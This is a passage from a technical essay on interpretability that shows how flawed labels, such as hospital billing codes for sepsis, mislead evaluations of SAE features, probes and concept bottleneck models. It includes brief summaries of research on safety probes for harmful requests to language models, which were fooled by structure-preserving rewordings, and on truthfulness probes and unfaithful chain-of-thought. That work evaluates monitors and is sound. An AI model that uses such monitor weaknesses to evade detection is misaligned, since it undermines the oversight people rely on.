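A model may have learned to predict which patients get a code, even when a patient's own code isn't in its input. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained their model to predict the next token in a patient's history, and some of those tokens are diagnoses. This training rewards the model for representing whatever leads staff to record a diagnosis, including habits unrelated to the illness.

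Their results show how quickly a model can pick up such habits. Diagnoses made up 1.5% of the tokens in MIMIC-IV but 18.1% in eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at 208 hospitals. The eICU patients almost certainly did not have twelve times as many illnesses per event, so most of the gap must come from how the two databases record diagnoses. The model trained on MIMIC-IV generated almost no diagnoses for eICU patients. After it was trained on eICU data for about another half hour, diagnoses made up 16.8% of its output, close to the 20.1% in the real records used for comparison.

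### Notes written to support a bill

Payment can affect the note as well as the code. When a coder asks a doctor to clarify "urosepsis", the answer becomes part of the record. If the doctor replies "sepsis" for a patient who had only a urinary infection, the note and the code contain the same mistake. A feature that responds to the note will then agree with the code, though both are wrong. AI scribes designed to draft notes that support billing could introduce the same kind of error into many notes at once.

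The evidence that payment changes diagnoses is stronger than the evidence that it changes the wording of notes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the code for a visit may depend more on reimbursement policy than on why the patient came. They cite a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. Some of those patients were probably depressed and would otherwise have gone undiagnosed, so the increase doesn't measure how many diagnoses were wrong.

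### Tests ordered because a doctor suspected the disease

A doctor who suspects sepsis will order blood cultures and a lactate test, and may write "probable sepsis" in the note. If that wording is still there at discharge, a US inpatient gets the sepsis code. A feature that responds to the test orders will also be on for this patient, even if the results were normal and the patient never had sepsis. If no doctor suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, there may be no orders and no code, so the feature and the code both miss the case.

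Agniel and colleagues measured how much information test orders contain apart from the results. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and asked how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race.

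The study compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them (68%).

The white blood cell count shows why. Doctors use it to look for infection, among other things.

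| White-cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| High, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| High, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors seldom order the test in the middle of the night unless someone is very ill. Part of the difference came from comparing inpatients with people at daytime clinics, but some of it remained after the researchers adjusted for the setting.

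Sicker patients also tend to have more entries in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A feature that responded only to frequent testing could therefore match the code for almost any serious disease.

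Neither study looked inside a model. Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, each with one kind of test, to predict survival rather than a diagnosis, and their data date from 2005 and 2006. Their results show that a model could learn a great deal from doctors' decisions to order tests, but not that any particular feature reflects those decisions.

### Codes used to choose or name a feature

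Researchers can introduce shared errors themselves when they use a billing code to choose a feature. Choosing the feature that best matches the code favours features that reproduce the coders' mistakes. Testing the chosen feature on new patients guards against a lucky match, but not against this problem, because coders make the same kinds of mistakes about the new patients.

A study can also use codes only when it names the features. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, trained SAEs on two language models for medical text. For each feature, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the ten passages that activated it most strongly, described the feature and chose ICD-10 codes from a list of search results. It assigned a code to between 48 and 58% of the features, depending on the model and layer.

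This procedure uses the ICD as a dictionary, without using patients' bills, so billing errors do not enter the names. But the names can suggest more than the evidence supports. The prompt requires five medical search terms for every feature, and if a feature responds to formatting, the terms must come from whatever medical context appears in the passages. A feature for line breaks could end up with the code for a disease because the lines happened to list that disease.

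### Features for the layout of a note

Mu and Chen found features for line breaks, list markers, brackets and section headings. Other features responded to the placeholders that replace names and dates when a hospital removes identifying details from its notes. Such a feature could match a diagnosis code if, for instance, one ward used its own template and also treated most of the patients with that diagnosis.

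Mu and Chen's method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), subtracts features identified as artifacts from the model's activations while the model learns to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They used Gemini to classify each feature three times, and removed a feature only if all three runs classified it as a formatting or de-identification artifact and unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run had classified as artifacts met this standard. No clinicians checked the list, and Mu and Chen say that clinician review would give stronger evidence. Three runs of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy.

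Removing the features raised AUC in five of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training, by up to 0.026, and lowered it slightly in the other three. In a separate test on one model, removing artifact features improved the predictions, but removing an equal number of features that Gemini had linked to mortality made them worse.

The improvement is a little puzzling, because if artifacts such as line breaks had been a reliable clue to death at this hospital, removing them should have made predictions worse for other patients there. They may have been mostly noise that the model had overfitted. The experiment used deaths from an external registry as its outcome, so it shows that a clinical model has features for document layout, but not that any of them matches a billing code.

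### Leakage when the label is correct

A score can be misleadingly high even if the label contains no errors. Sainsbury and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each patient's average FlatASCEND SAE feature values to predict which patients would die in hospital. They compared the result with those from the model's original activations and from simple token counts. The table gives the AUCs.

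| Input to the classifier | eICU, first 48 hours | eICU, full record | MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | MIMIC-IV, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| Original activations | 0.880 | 0.967 | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| Token counts | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.945 |

The full records include events close to death, such as orders for comfort care and the withdrawal of treatment. Sainsbury and colleagues conclude that these events reveal the outcome, and they treat only the 48-hour results as a fair test. The model's vocabulary also includes a token for death. The researchers excluded this token from the token counts but don't mention excluding it when computing the SAE features, so the token may account for some of the near-perfect scores.

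This is label leakage, which *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) describes as contamination of a model's inputs with outcome information. No coding error is involved. The hospital knows who died, so a classifier with an AUC of 0.998 does identify those patients, but too late to count as a prediction. A paperwork feature, by contrast, matches the label but does badly when checked against the truth.

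Like shared errors, leakage can change which method looks best. On the full records, the SAE features beat the original activations in both databases. On the first 48 hours of records, they did clearly worse in MIMIC-IV and slightly worse in eICU, where the difference was within the statistical uncertainty.

Cutting the record off at 48 hours prevents most of this leakage by excluding codes that staff added at discharge, but it removes only some of the shared errors. For example, the record can still contain a mistaken diagnosis that a doctor wrote down on the first day and a coder later copied into the claim.

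### When following the paperwork is legitimate

The paperwork feature might be exactly what someone building billing software wants. If the claim is only that the feature predicts the code, an F1 of 1.00 is a success. It may also be an accurate finding about the model, since a model trained on hospital records can be expected to represent what hospitals record. A researcher who names the feature "sepsis code" has described it correctly.

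Even this claim fails if the feature only detects a code already written in the input. Billing software has to suggest a code before anyone has assigned it, so the researcher should score the feature on records that end before that point.

In a related objection, Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat the effects of hospital routines as noise, because the timing of a test reflects a doctor's experience and judgement, which may appear nowhere else in the record. A feature that follows a doctor's suspicion can therefore be a useful sign of disease, sometimes a better one than a laboratory result. But it would depend on doctors continuing to order tests the same way, and it would be least useful for patients whose illness they had not suspected.

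The difference between the two claims matters in practice when a hospital wants to find patients whose disease its staff failed to record. The perfect disease feature would find all 500 such patients in the running example, even though its F1 against the code is 0.60. The paperwork feature, which has an F1 of 1.00, would find none of them.

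## Training probes and concept models on flawed labels

When a researcher scores an existing feature against a diagnosis code, errors in the code affect only the feature's score. But a probe learns from its labels, so if the code is usually wrong about a certain kind of patient, a probe trained on it can learn to be wrong about those patients too. If it does, testing the probe on correct labels will reveal the mistake but won't fix it.

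### Four combinations of training and test labels

A researcher can train a probe on correct or flawed labels and test it on either. In the running example, coders record a disease for 500 of the 1,000 patients who have it and for 180 of the 9,000 who do not. Suppose, as before, that they record 450 of the 500 severe cases but only 50 of the 500 mild ones. Suppose also that all 180 false codes belong to 300 patients whose doctors suspected the disease before tests ruled it out.

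If the activations distinguish these groups and training data are plentiful, a probe trained on the code learns how often patients in each group have the code: 90% of severe cases, 60% of the ruled-out group, 10% of mild cases and nobody else. At a 50% threshold, it flags the 500 severe cases and the 300 ruled-out patients. A probe trained on correct labels flags exactly the 1,000 patients with the disease.

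| Training labels | Test labels | What the score measures | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | How well a probe can detect the disease | 1.00 |
| Correct | Code | How closely a good detector matches the code | 0.60 |
| Code | Correct | How well a probe that learned from the code detects the disease | 0.56 |
| Code | Code | How well that probe predicts the code | 0.85 |

Researchers who have only the code can calculate only the last score, which does not reveal the probe's errors. The probe misses every mild case and raises 300 false alarms, yet its F1 against the code is 0.85, higher than the 0.60 a perfect detector would get.

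The threshold causes some of the probe's errors. At 5%, the probe would flag 1,300 patients, including all 1,000 with the disease, and its true F1 would rise to 0.87. But its F1 against the code would fall to 0.69, so a researcher without correct labels would have no reason to choose that threshold. No threshold can remove the remaining errors, because the probe ranks the ruled-out patients above the mild cases.

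### Random errors in a probe's training labels

Random errors do less lasting harm. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient with given activations has the disease. If coders miss a share $m$ of true cases and wrongly code a share $f$ of the others, a formula from Menon and colleagues gives the chance that this patient has the code:

$$P(\text{code}) = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

With the error rates in the running example, this is $0.02 + 0.48p$. It rises with $p$, so a probe that learned it perfectly would rank patients in the right order. But it never exceeds 50%, even for patients who certainly have the disease, so the usual threshold of 50% would be too high.

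A probe trained on limited data will learn this relation imperfectly, and label errors magnify the consequences. If a share $r$ of all labels flips at random, a probe's shortfall from the best possible accuracy can be up to $1/(1-2r)$ times as large on correct labels as on the flawed ones. With 40% of labels flipped, a probe that falls one percentage point short on the flawed labels could fall five points short on correct ones.

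Kantamneni and colleagues measured how random label errors affect probes on 113 datasets. They flipped training labels at random, at 11 rates from 0 to 50%, and kept the test labels clean. They suggest that such errors are worth studying partly because some users who supply data may answer at random.

They compared two probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B, a logistic regression on the original activations and a probe that used 128 features from an SAE with about 16,000. They had hoped that features standing for single concepts would help a probe learn from poor data. On average, the SAE probe had no advantage at any noise level. It did better on some datasets but performed poorly as the noise increased. They also found no benefit when they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B.

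In their other experiments, the researchers chose among several methods by testing each on a validation set, data held back for that purpose. They could not do this here because the validation labels were flawed too. Anyone who tunes a probe against a billing code has the same problem.

The SAE probe also used the labels to select its 128 features, choosing those whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. Random errors shrink all these differences by the same factor, PPV + NPV − 1, so with enough data the right features still rank highest. Errors that depend on paperwork can change the ranking, for example by placing a feature for test orders higher.

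Label errors in real data are sometimes too small to matter much. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes probes trained on stored labels that marked some correct answers as incorrect. Correcting those labels changed one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%, the largest reported change. The stored labels also counted an answer as incorrect if the grader could not parse it, so a probe could have learned to detect unusual formatting along with faulty reasoning. With this kind of check, researchers can tell whether the errors damaged the probe itself only if they retrain it on the corrected labels.

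### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts its answer from them. Given a photograph of a bird, it might predict "grey body" and "orange bill", and from those "Heermann's gull". A person can inspect the concepts, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes. But training the model requires a label for every concept in every image, and many of those labels can be wrong.

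In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped labels in a dataset of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. They also measured concept alignment, or how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Concept alignment | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
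| 0% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Alignment fell by about 7% for each additional 10 percentage points of noise. Flipping only the concept labels reduced species accuracy nearly as much as flipping both the concept and species labels.

Concept accuracy is still fairly high at 40% noise because it is averaged over all the concepts. Most of the loss in accuracy came from about 23% of them. The model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, and right about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identifying the bird were all in the less accurate group.

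Label errors are especially harmful for rare concepts, for the same reason that they are for rare diseases. If a concept is present in 5% of images and 40% of its labels flip at random, only about 7% of the images labeled positive show it.

Correcting concepts by hand recovered only some of the lost accuracy. At 40% noise, species accuracy reached 53.1% even when every concept was right, less than the model trained on clean labels achieved with no corrections. The step from concepts to species had also been trained on flawed labels, and it gave too little weight to informative concepts and too much to irrelevant ones.

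Park and colleagues propose a remedy in two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights $w$ at which the loss $\ell$ stays low even after the worst small change $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} \ell(w+\varepsilon).$$

The second is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. At 20% noise, the training method raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%, and ten corrections per image then raised it to 85.1%. Most of the gain came from the corrections, since ten per image brought the ordinary model to 82.0%. At 40% noise, the training method and corrections together reached only 12.4%.

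### Training on preferences

Ordinary training treats each concept label as correct. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which assumes only that the label is better than a guess drawn from the model's own predictions. If the guess and the label agree, the model doesn't change.

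If the model gives a label a probability of $\pi$, ordinary training adjusts the model in proportion to $1-\pi$, and CPO does so on average in proportion to $(1-\pi)^2$. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore distort CPO's updates no more than those of ordinary training. This guarantee is limited because CPO also learns less from correct labels. When a confident model gives a wrong label a probability of $\pi = 0.1$, CPO reduces the adjustment only from 0.90 to 0.81.

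The experimental results are more persuasive. These are for the same bird dataset, with correct species labels throughout:

| Errors added to the concept labels | Species accuracy, ordinary | Species accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, ordinary | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| More where annotators were less confident | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
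| 40% of groups of related concepts altered | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO helped in every row, but on a dataset of celebrity photographs with no added errors, it lowered concept AUC from 0.873 to 0.857 even though it improved the final answers.

### Good answers from badly learned concepts

In the last row of that table, the CPO model identifies species almost as well as it does with clean labels, but its concept AUC drops from 0.952 to 0.695. Checking only species accuracy would not reveal that the model's concept predictions, such as "red wings", were no longer reliable.

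The two steps were trained together in these experiments, so the concept predictions can carry information about the species even when they don't match the concepts they are named after. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the steps together on a dataset of 50 kinds of animals. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model classified 81.7% of the animals correctly, although its concept accuracy was 57.4%.

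Systematic errors can also go unnoticed. Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT decide which concepts applied to each bird species. By their measure, its annotations agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Yet a model trained on them identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human annotations. Flipping just 10% of labels at random had lowered accuracy by much more, 16.6 points. This is probably because ChatGPT made the same mistakes for every bird of a species, so even a wrong description could help identify the species.

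### Errors that depend on the case

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, regardless of the example's content. But administrative errors often vary with the payer, the hospital or the writer's dialect, and a model may be able to detect all three. For instance, classifiers trained on hate-speech labels biased against African American English reproduced the bias.

A few experiments come closer to this. For the second row of the CPO table, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels annotators were most confident about, rising to 40% of those they were least confident about. Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens and flipped labels more often for images near the boundary between the two digits. An ordinary linear classifier was still 98.7% accurate on clean test labels when 16% of its training labels were wrong, and 82.6% accurate when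 39% were. A method that also estimated how the error rate varied did better with 39% of labels wrong, reaching 87.7% accuracy.

Both experiments concentrate the errors in difficult cases. This is fairly harmless because it tends to preserve the overall ranking, but mistakes by real annotators can be worse. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for training detectors of unsupported statements by language models, with carefully checked test labels and four flawed sets of training labels. Some sets have random errors and others have errors that depend on the case. The case-dependent errors significantly hindered detection, unlike the random ones. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which the language model BERT performed well with random errors but poorly with case-dependent ones. Methods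 designed to handle noisy labels did not always help, and sometimes made the results worse.

These studies concern text classifiers in general, and neither looks at billing codes. In the most extreme example for probes, every label is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a statement is true, trained only on tasks in which a language model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer and the prescribed answer are then the same in every training example, so the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. On tasks that call for a false answer, these probes had AUCs near zero at the final layer, because they followed the prescribed answer. Probes trained on a mixture of both kinds of task, with randomised output codes, reached an AUC of 1.000. A sepsis probe would have the same problem if the patients with sepsis in its training data were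 exactly the patients with paperwork for it.

Experiments that flip labels at random can predict some effects of administrative errors. They show how much more data a probe will need when labels are unreliable, and that probes for rare concepts will be affected most. They cannot predict which patients a probe will get wrong, because random errors have no systematic pattern. More data helps a probe average out random errors, but it makes the probe learn systematic errors more precisely.

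A more realistic simulation would start from a dataset with correct labels and introduce errors at the rates found in each hospital or dialect group. Researchers could train one probe on those labels and another on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Testing both on correct labels would show how much of the harm comes from error rates differing between groups.

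## Tests that separate a condition from its paperwork

A feature with a high score against a sepsis code may follow the disease or the way staff recorded it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A researcher needs cases where the disease and the record do not match. The five kinds of test below can supply such cases, and are listed roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | If the feature follows the condition | If the feature follows the paperwork |
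|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | It still predicts the label among cases with the same site, payer, length and format | It predicts little within such groups |
| Paired edits | It responds when the illness described in the text changes, and hardly responds to new wording | It responds to the wording and hardly to the illness |
| Rule change | The share of patients with the feature on stays level | That share jumps along with the label |
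| Other sites | It still detects the condition where staff record it differently | It detects the condition less well there |
| Intervention | Changing it alters the model's predictions about the patient's body | Changing it mainly alters predictions about what staff will record |

### Baselines that cannot see the concept

A surface baseline is a simple classifier that predicts the label from information that does not describe the condition. For a hospital record, that information could be the length of the notes, their template, the hospital, the date and the payer. If the baseline predicts the billing code about as well as the feature does, the feature's score is weak evidence that it detects anything medical.

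In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built baseline predictors for datasets that researchers use to check AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The predictors could use only surface properties such as length, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words. Four of the five public datasets contain pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The best predictor picked that answer in 54.7 to 67.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

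The baseline must be given the same input as the system it is compared with. Predictors given one answer at a time had only 0.07 to 0.30 agreement with the labels after correction for chance, which seems harmless, but they could not compare the lengths of two answers. In one dataset, RewardBench, the better answer was the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs. Its designers had limited the length of the better answers to stop judges from favouring long ones, which made brevity a clue to the label.

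Chen and colleagues call a label "provenance-inherited" if it comes from how the item was produced rather than from an independent reading of it. A dataset that labels every post from one forum "hateful" and every post from another "harmless" has inherited labels. In one such dataset, predictors using only surface features were right on 99.6% of pairs. Agreement with inherited labels proves little, even if they are all correct, because a classifier can match them without using the posts' meaning. A diagnosis code is partly inherited, since it depends on the hospital, payer and coding software as well as on the patient.

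Labels from careful readers can have the same weakness. The dataset that surface predictors matched best, at 67.4%, consists of human votes. The voters may have preferred answers of a certain length, or length may have correlated with something else they liked.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended in a period and the human text more often in a space. Another feature picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although it responded to strings of numbers.

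If a baseline does well, the researcher can score the feature again using only cases that the baseline cannot tell apart. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did this for methods that try to detect when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the human labels with an AUC of 0.696, at least as well as any specialised metric, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance, but a language model prompted to judge the reasoning did, with an AUC of 0.679.

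For a sepsis feature, the equivalent is a separate score for each combination of hospital and payer. Suppose two hospitals each treat 5,000 patients, and one codes 600 for sepsis while the other codes 80. A feature that only tracks whether a patient was at the first hospital would have an AUC of 0.71 across all patients and 0.50 within each hospital.

This test can be too harsh. Sicker patients have longer notes, and a hospital with a large intensive-care unit treats more sepsis, so a strong baseline may predict well partly because its clues reflect the disease. Comparing only patients with equally long notes would then hide some of what a good feature detects. The test can also be too lenient, because a baseline includes only the clues the researcher thought of.

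### Paired edits

A researcher can edit the input to create cases where the condition and the paperwork differ. In grammar, for example, the verb in "The key to the cabinets is" depends on "key", not "cabinets", so a feature for the subject's number should respond when "key" becomes "keys" but not when "cabinets" becomes "cabinet". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes 32,000 prompts of this kind, built from ten sentence templates. Both versions of a prompt have the same number of tokens, and the final test uses none of the templates or words used to choose features.

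A clinical version needs four notes that all describe the 71-year-old woman with a urinary infection and a fever, and list the same tests and treatment.

| | "Impression: sepsis. Sepsis pathway started." | "Impression: urinary infection. Ward care continued." |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 82/45, newly confused, lactate 4.6, creatinine doubled | A | B |
| Blood pressure 128/76, alert, lactate 1.1, creatinine normal | C | D |

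In A and B she has signs of organ failure, and in C and D she does not. Under US rules, a coder would assign a sepsis code for A and C but not for B and D. The average effect of each kind of edit on the feature is

$$\text{condition effect} = \frac{(A-C)+(B-D)}{2}, \qquad \text{paperwork effect} = \frac{(A-B)+(C-D)}{2},$$

where each letter now stands for the feature's value on that note. If the values were 8.0, 2.5, 7.1 and 1.2, the condition effect would be 1.1 and the paperwork effect 5.7. This feature responds mostly to the doctor's wording. To check for test orders as well, the researcher could compare notes that report a normal lactate with notes in which nobody ordered the test.

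It is reasonable for the feature to respond somewhat to the word "sepsis", because the doctor examined the patient and the word is evidence about her condition. Note B is the most informative of the four. If the feature's activation stays low on B, the feature is missing organ failure that the note plainly describes. Note C is harder to interpret, since the model may have seen few notes that diagnose sepsis in a patient with normal results.

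*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used edits like these to test probes that detect harmful requests to language models. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, so each request's label came from its dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread".

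| Test prompts | Share the probes classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original harmful requests | 99–100% |
| Same structure, made harmless | 8–37% |
| Harmless versions, reworded | 83–100% |

The probes still classified most of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded these versions for two of the four datasets, the probes classified nearly all of them correctly, so the original phrasing had caused the errors. The probes also misclassified 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simpler clue, available from the start, was that classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the original task.

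Researchers should report results both for edits that should change a feature's response and for edits that shouldn't, because a feature that never responds to anything passes every test of the second kind. Chen and colleagues had seven AI judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of edits that left the claim's meaning alone, which by itself would suggest they were reliable, but they changed it for only 31.9% of edits that made the claim go too far.

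Edits can change more or less than the researcher intended. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pad sentences without altering their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Human readers judged that 67% of the first 46 padded sentences claimed more or less than the originals. Three revisions of the prompt did not solve this, but a program that rejected a list of such phrases reduced the share to 11%. In another set of 45 edits, meant to turn a single observation into a general statement, readers confirmed the intended change in only 26. Clinicians who don't know which version is the original should therefore check edited notes before anyone uses them.

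Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose a variation that researchers could apply to real notes. They score a text and a neutral rewrite of it, then subtract:

$$\text{adjusted score} = f(\text{text}) - f(\text{neutral rewrite}).$$

For sepsis, the rewrite would replace the signs of organ failure with normal findings and keep everything else, including the doctor's wording. Subtracting the feature's activation on the rewritten note from its activation on the original would then remove most of the effect of the note's template and length. If the rewrite changed anything else, the difference could reflect that change too.

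### A change in the rules

Sometimes an institution changes its paperwork on a known date while its patients stay much the same. In April 2017, new national guidance aimed to have English hospitals code sepsis more often as the main diagnosis. *Rising rates of sepsis in England* (Allen, Bechman and colleagues, 2025) found that admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis more than doubled that year. Further guidance in 2018 gave hospitals more discretion and acknowledged that the earlier rules had probably led to over-reporting. Coded admissions then fell by 22%.

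The rate of death certificates that mentioned sepsis, by contrast, was fairly stable from 2014 until the pandemic. If the number of patients with sepsis had really doubled, deaths would probably have risen too, unless the additional cases were mild. Death certificates are also paperwork, but the coding guidance did not apply to them.

Other things changed around the time of the guidance. The UK Health Security Agency's *Non-technical summary of the protocol for the identification of sepsis cases* puts the rise in coded admissions at 300% and notes that it also coincided with payments for better detection of sepsis. An international committee had published a new definition of sepsis in 2016. *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia* also reports a change in trend in 2016–17, although the English guidance did not apply in Australia. The fall after the 2018 revision is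 the best evidence that the guidance itself affected coding, because neither a new definition nor better detection would explain it.

A researcher could use the English change to test a sepsis feature as follows:

1. Train the model and the SAE only on records from before April 2017. Choose the feature and its threshold on those records, and change nothing afterwards.
2. For each month before and after the change, calculate the share of patients with the code and the share with the feature on.
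3. Do the same for a measure that coders do not control, such as positive blood cultures, and check that doctors did not start ordering more of them.
4. Estimate the size of the jump in each series.

Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, used a suitable regression for the last step when they studied the US switch to ICD-10 in October 2015:

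$$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d\,D_t(t-t_0) + s_{\text{month}} + \text{error}.$$

$y_t$ is the share in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the change, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. $s_{\text{month}}$ adjusts for seasonal variation, $c$ measures the immediate jump, and $d$ measures any change in the trend.

Suppose new guidance doubles the number of patients given the code in the running example. Coders now assign it to 750 of the 1,000 patients who have the disease and 610 of the 9,000 who don't.

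| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 680 | 1,360 |
| Patients with the perfect disease feature on | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Its F1 against the code | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Patients with the paperwork feature on | 680 | 1,360 |
| Its F1 against the code | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The F1 scores barely change, so a researcher who tracked only those would learn almost nothing. The number of patients for whom the feature is active clearly distinguishes the two.

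A feature that stays level after a coding rule changes gives weaker evidence than one that jumps. The rule changes the codes and perhaps the wording of notes, but not necessarily which tests doctors order, so a feature that tracks test orders would also stay level. If the model never receives codes or notes, none of its features can respond to the new rule. In that case, the researcher can train one probe on codes from before the change and another on codes from after it, then run both on the same patients. If training data are plentiful and the patients in the two periods are similar, most of the difference in whom the probes flag comes from the change in labeling.

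A label can also become much more common without any change in how hospitals record a case. Ellis and colleagues examined insurance claims for more than 18 million Americans. At the switch to ICD-10, recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in one widely used system for grouping codes but showed no meaningful change in another system that grouped the same claims. The first system had started to count a common type of heart attack that the second had always included. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the first system, largely because ICD-10 has single codes that link diabetes to other conditions.

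The records in MIMIC-IV span this switch. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) removed every input based on ICD codes from a sepsis model and retrained the model to see how much the switch had affected it.

Researchers can sometimes repair the label. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) describes a test result for poor kidney function that laboratories reported under different names depending on the formula they used. When laboratories changed formulas between 2017 and 2018, a model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result's name had changed. Combining the six versions into one label gave a steady rate of 2.5 to 3.1% a year.

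Hospitals may respond to the same rule differently. The British health-data company Dr Foster (2019) found inconsistent sepsis coding across English hospital trusts around the time of the two changes. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that some centres reported higher sepsis mortality during those years and others reported lower. Hospitals whose coding hardly changed can therefore serve as a comparison group. If a feature jumps only at hospitals where the coding jumped, it probably tracks the coding rather than the condition.

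The same test works for moderation, and the researcher can use the same posts under both versions of a policy. With Karg's collection of platform rules, the researcher can find posts that one version prohibited and the next allowed. A feature's value on a given post does not depend on the policy in force, so the researcher can check which version the feature matches on those posts. Comparing posts from before and after the change would be riskier, because users may write differently once the rules allow more.

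### Other sites and countries

Testing a feature at another hospital shows whether it depends on the first hospital's templates and routines, but much less about whether it depends on practices the two hospitals share. US hospitals follow the same rule about coding "suspected" diagnoses, and many have the same financial reasons to record sepsis. A feature that tracks these shared practices rather than the disease could work equally well in Boston and Seattle. Replication at several American sites, as in *Glyph*, is therefore better at ruling out explanations based on one hospital's practices than those based on national ones.

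Comparing countries with different payment and coding practices provides a stronger test. For example, coded sepsis rose in the US and fell in Hong Kong. Even countries that use the same codes adopt them at different times. In Spain, explicit codes identified 13,156 cases of severe sepsis in 2006 and 30,026 in 2011, according to *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis*. In US emergency departments, the use of explicit codes was fairly stable until 2011 and then tripled over seven years, according to *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments*.

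The foreign site's own codes are a poor way to score the feature, because their errors differ from those in the original site's codes. Scored against explicit sepsis codes, even a feature that detected sepsis perfectly would have a precision of about 0.32 in the US hospitals that Rhee and colleagues reviewed and 0.05 in Hong Kong. The researcher needs to score the feature against the same clinical definition, or the same kind of chart review, at each site.

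A real drop in performance can also have causes unrelated to paperwork. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A sepsis feature could similarly fail abroad if the notes used other abbreviations or the laboratory reported results in other units. That failure would show that the feature is narrower than its name suggests, but not that it tracks billing.

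Even a new dataset in the same language can reveal that a feature is narrow. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested were almost perfectly accurate on the original datasets, but they detected between 0 and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that was not used to train them.

### Intervening on the feature

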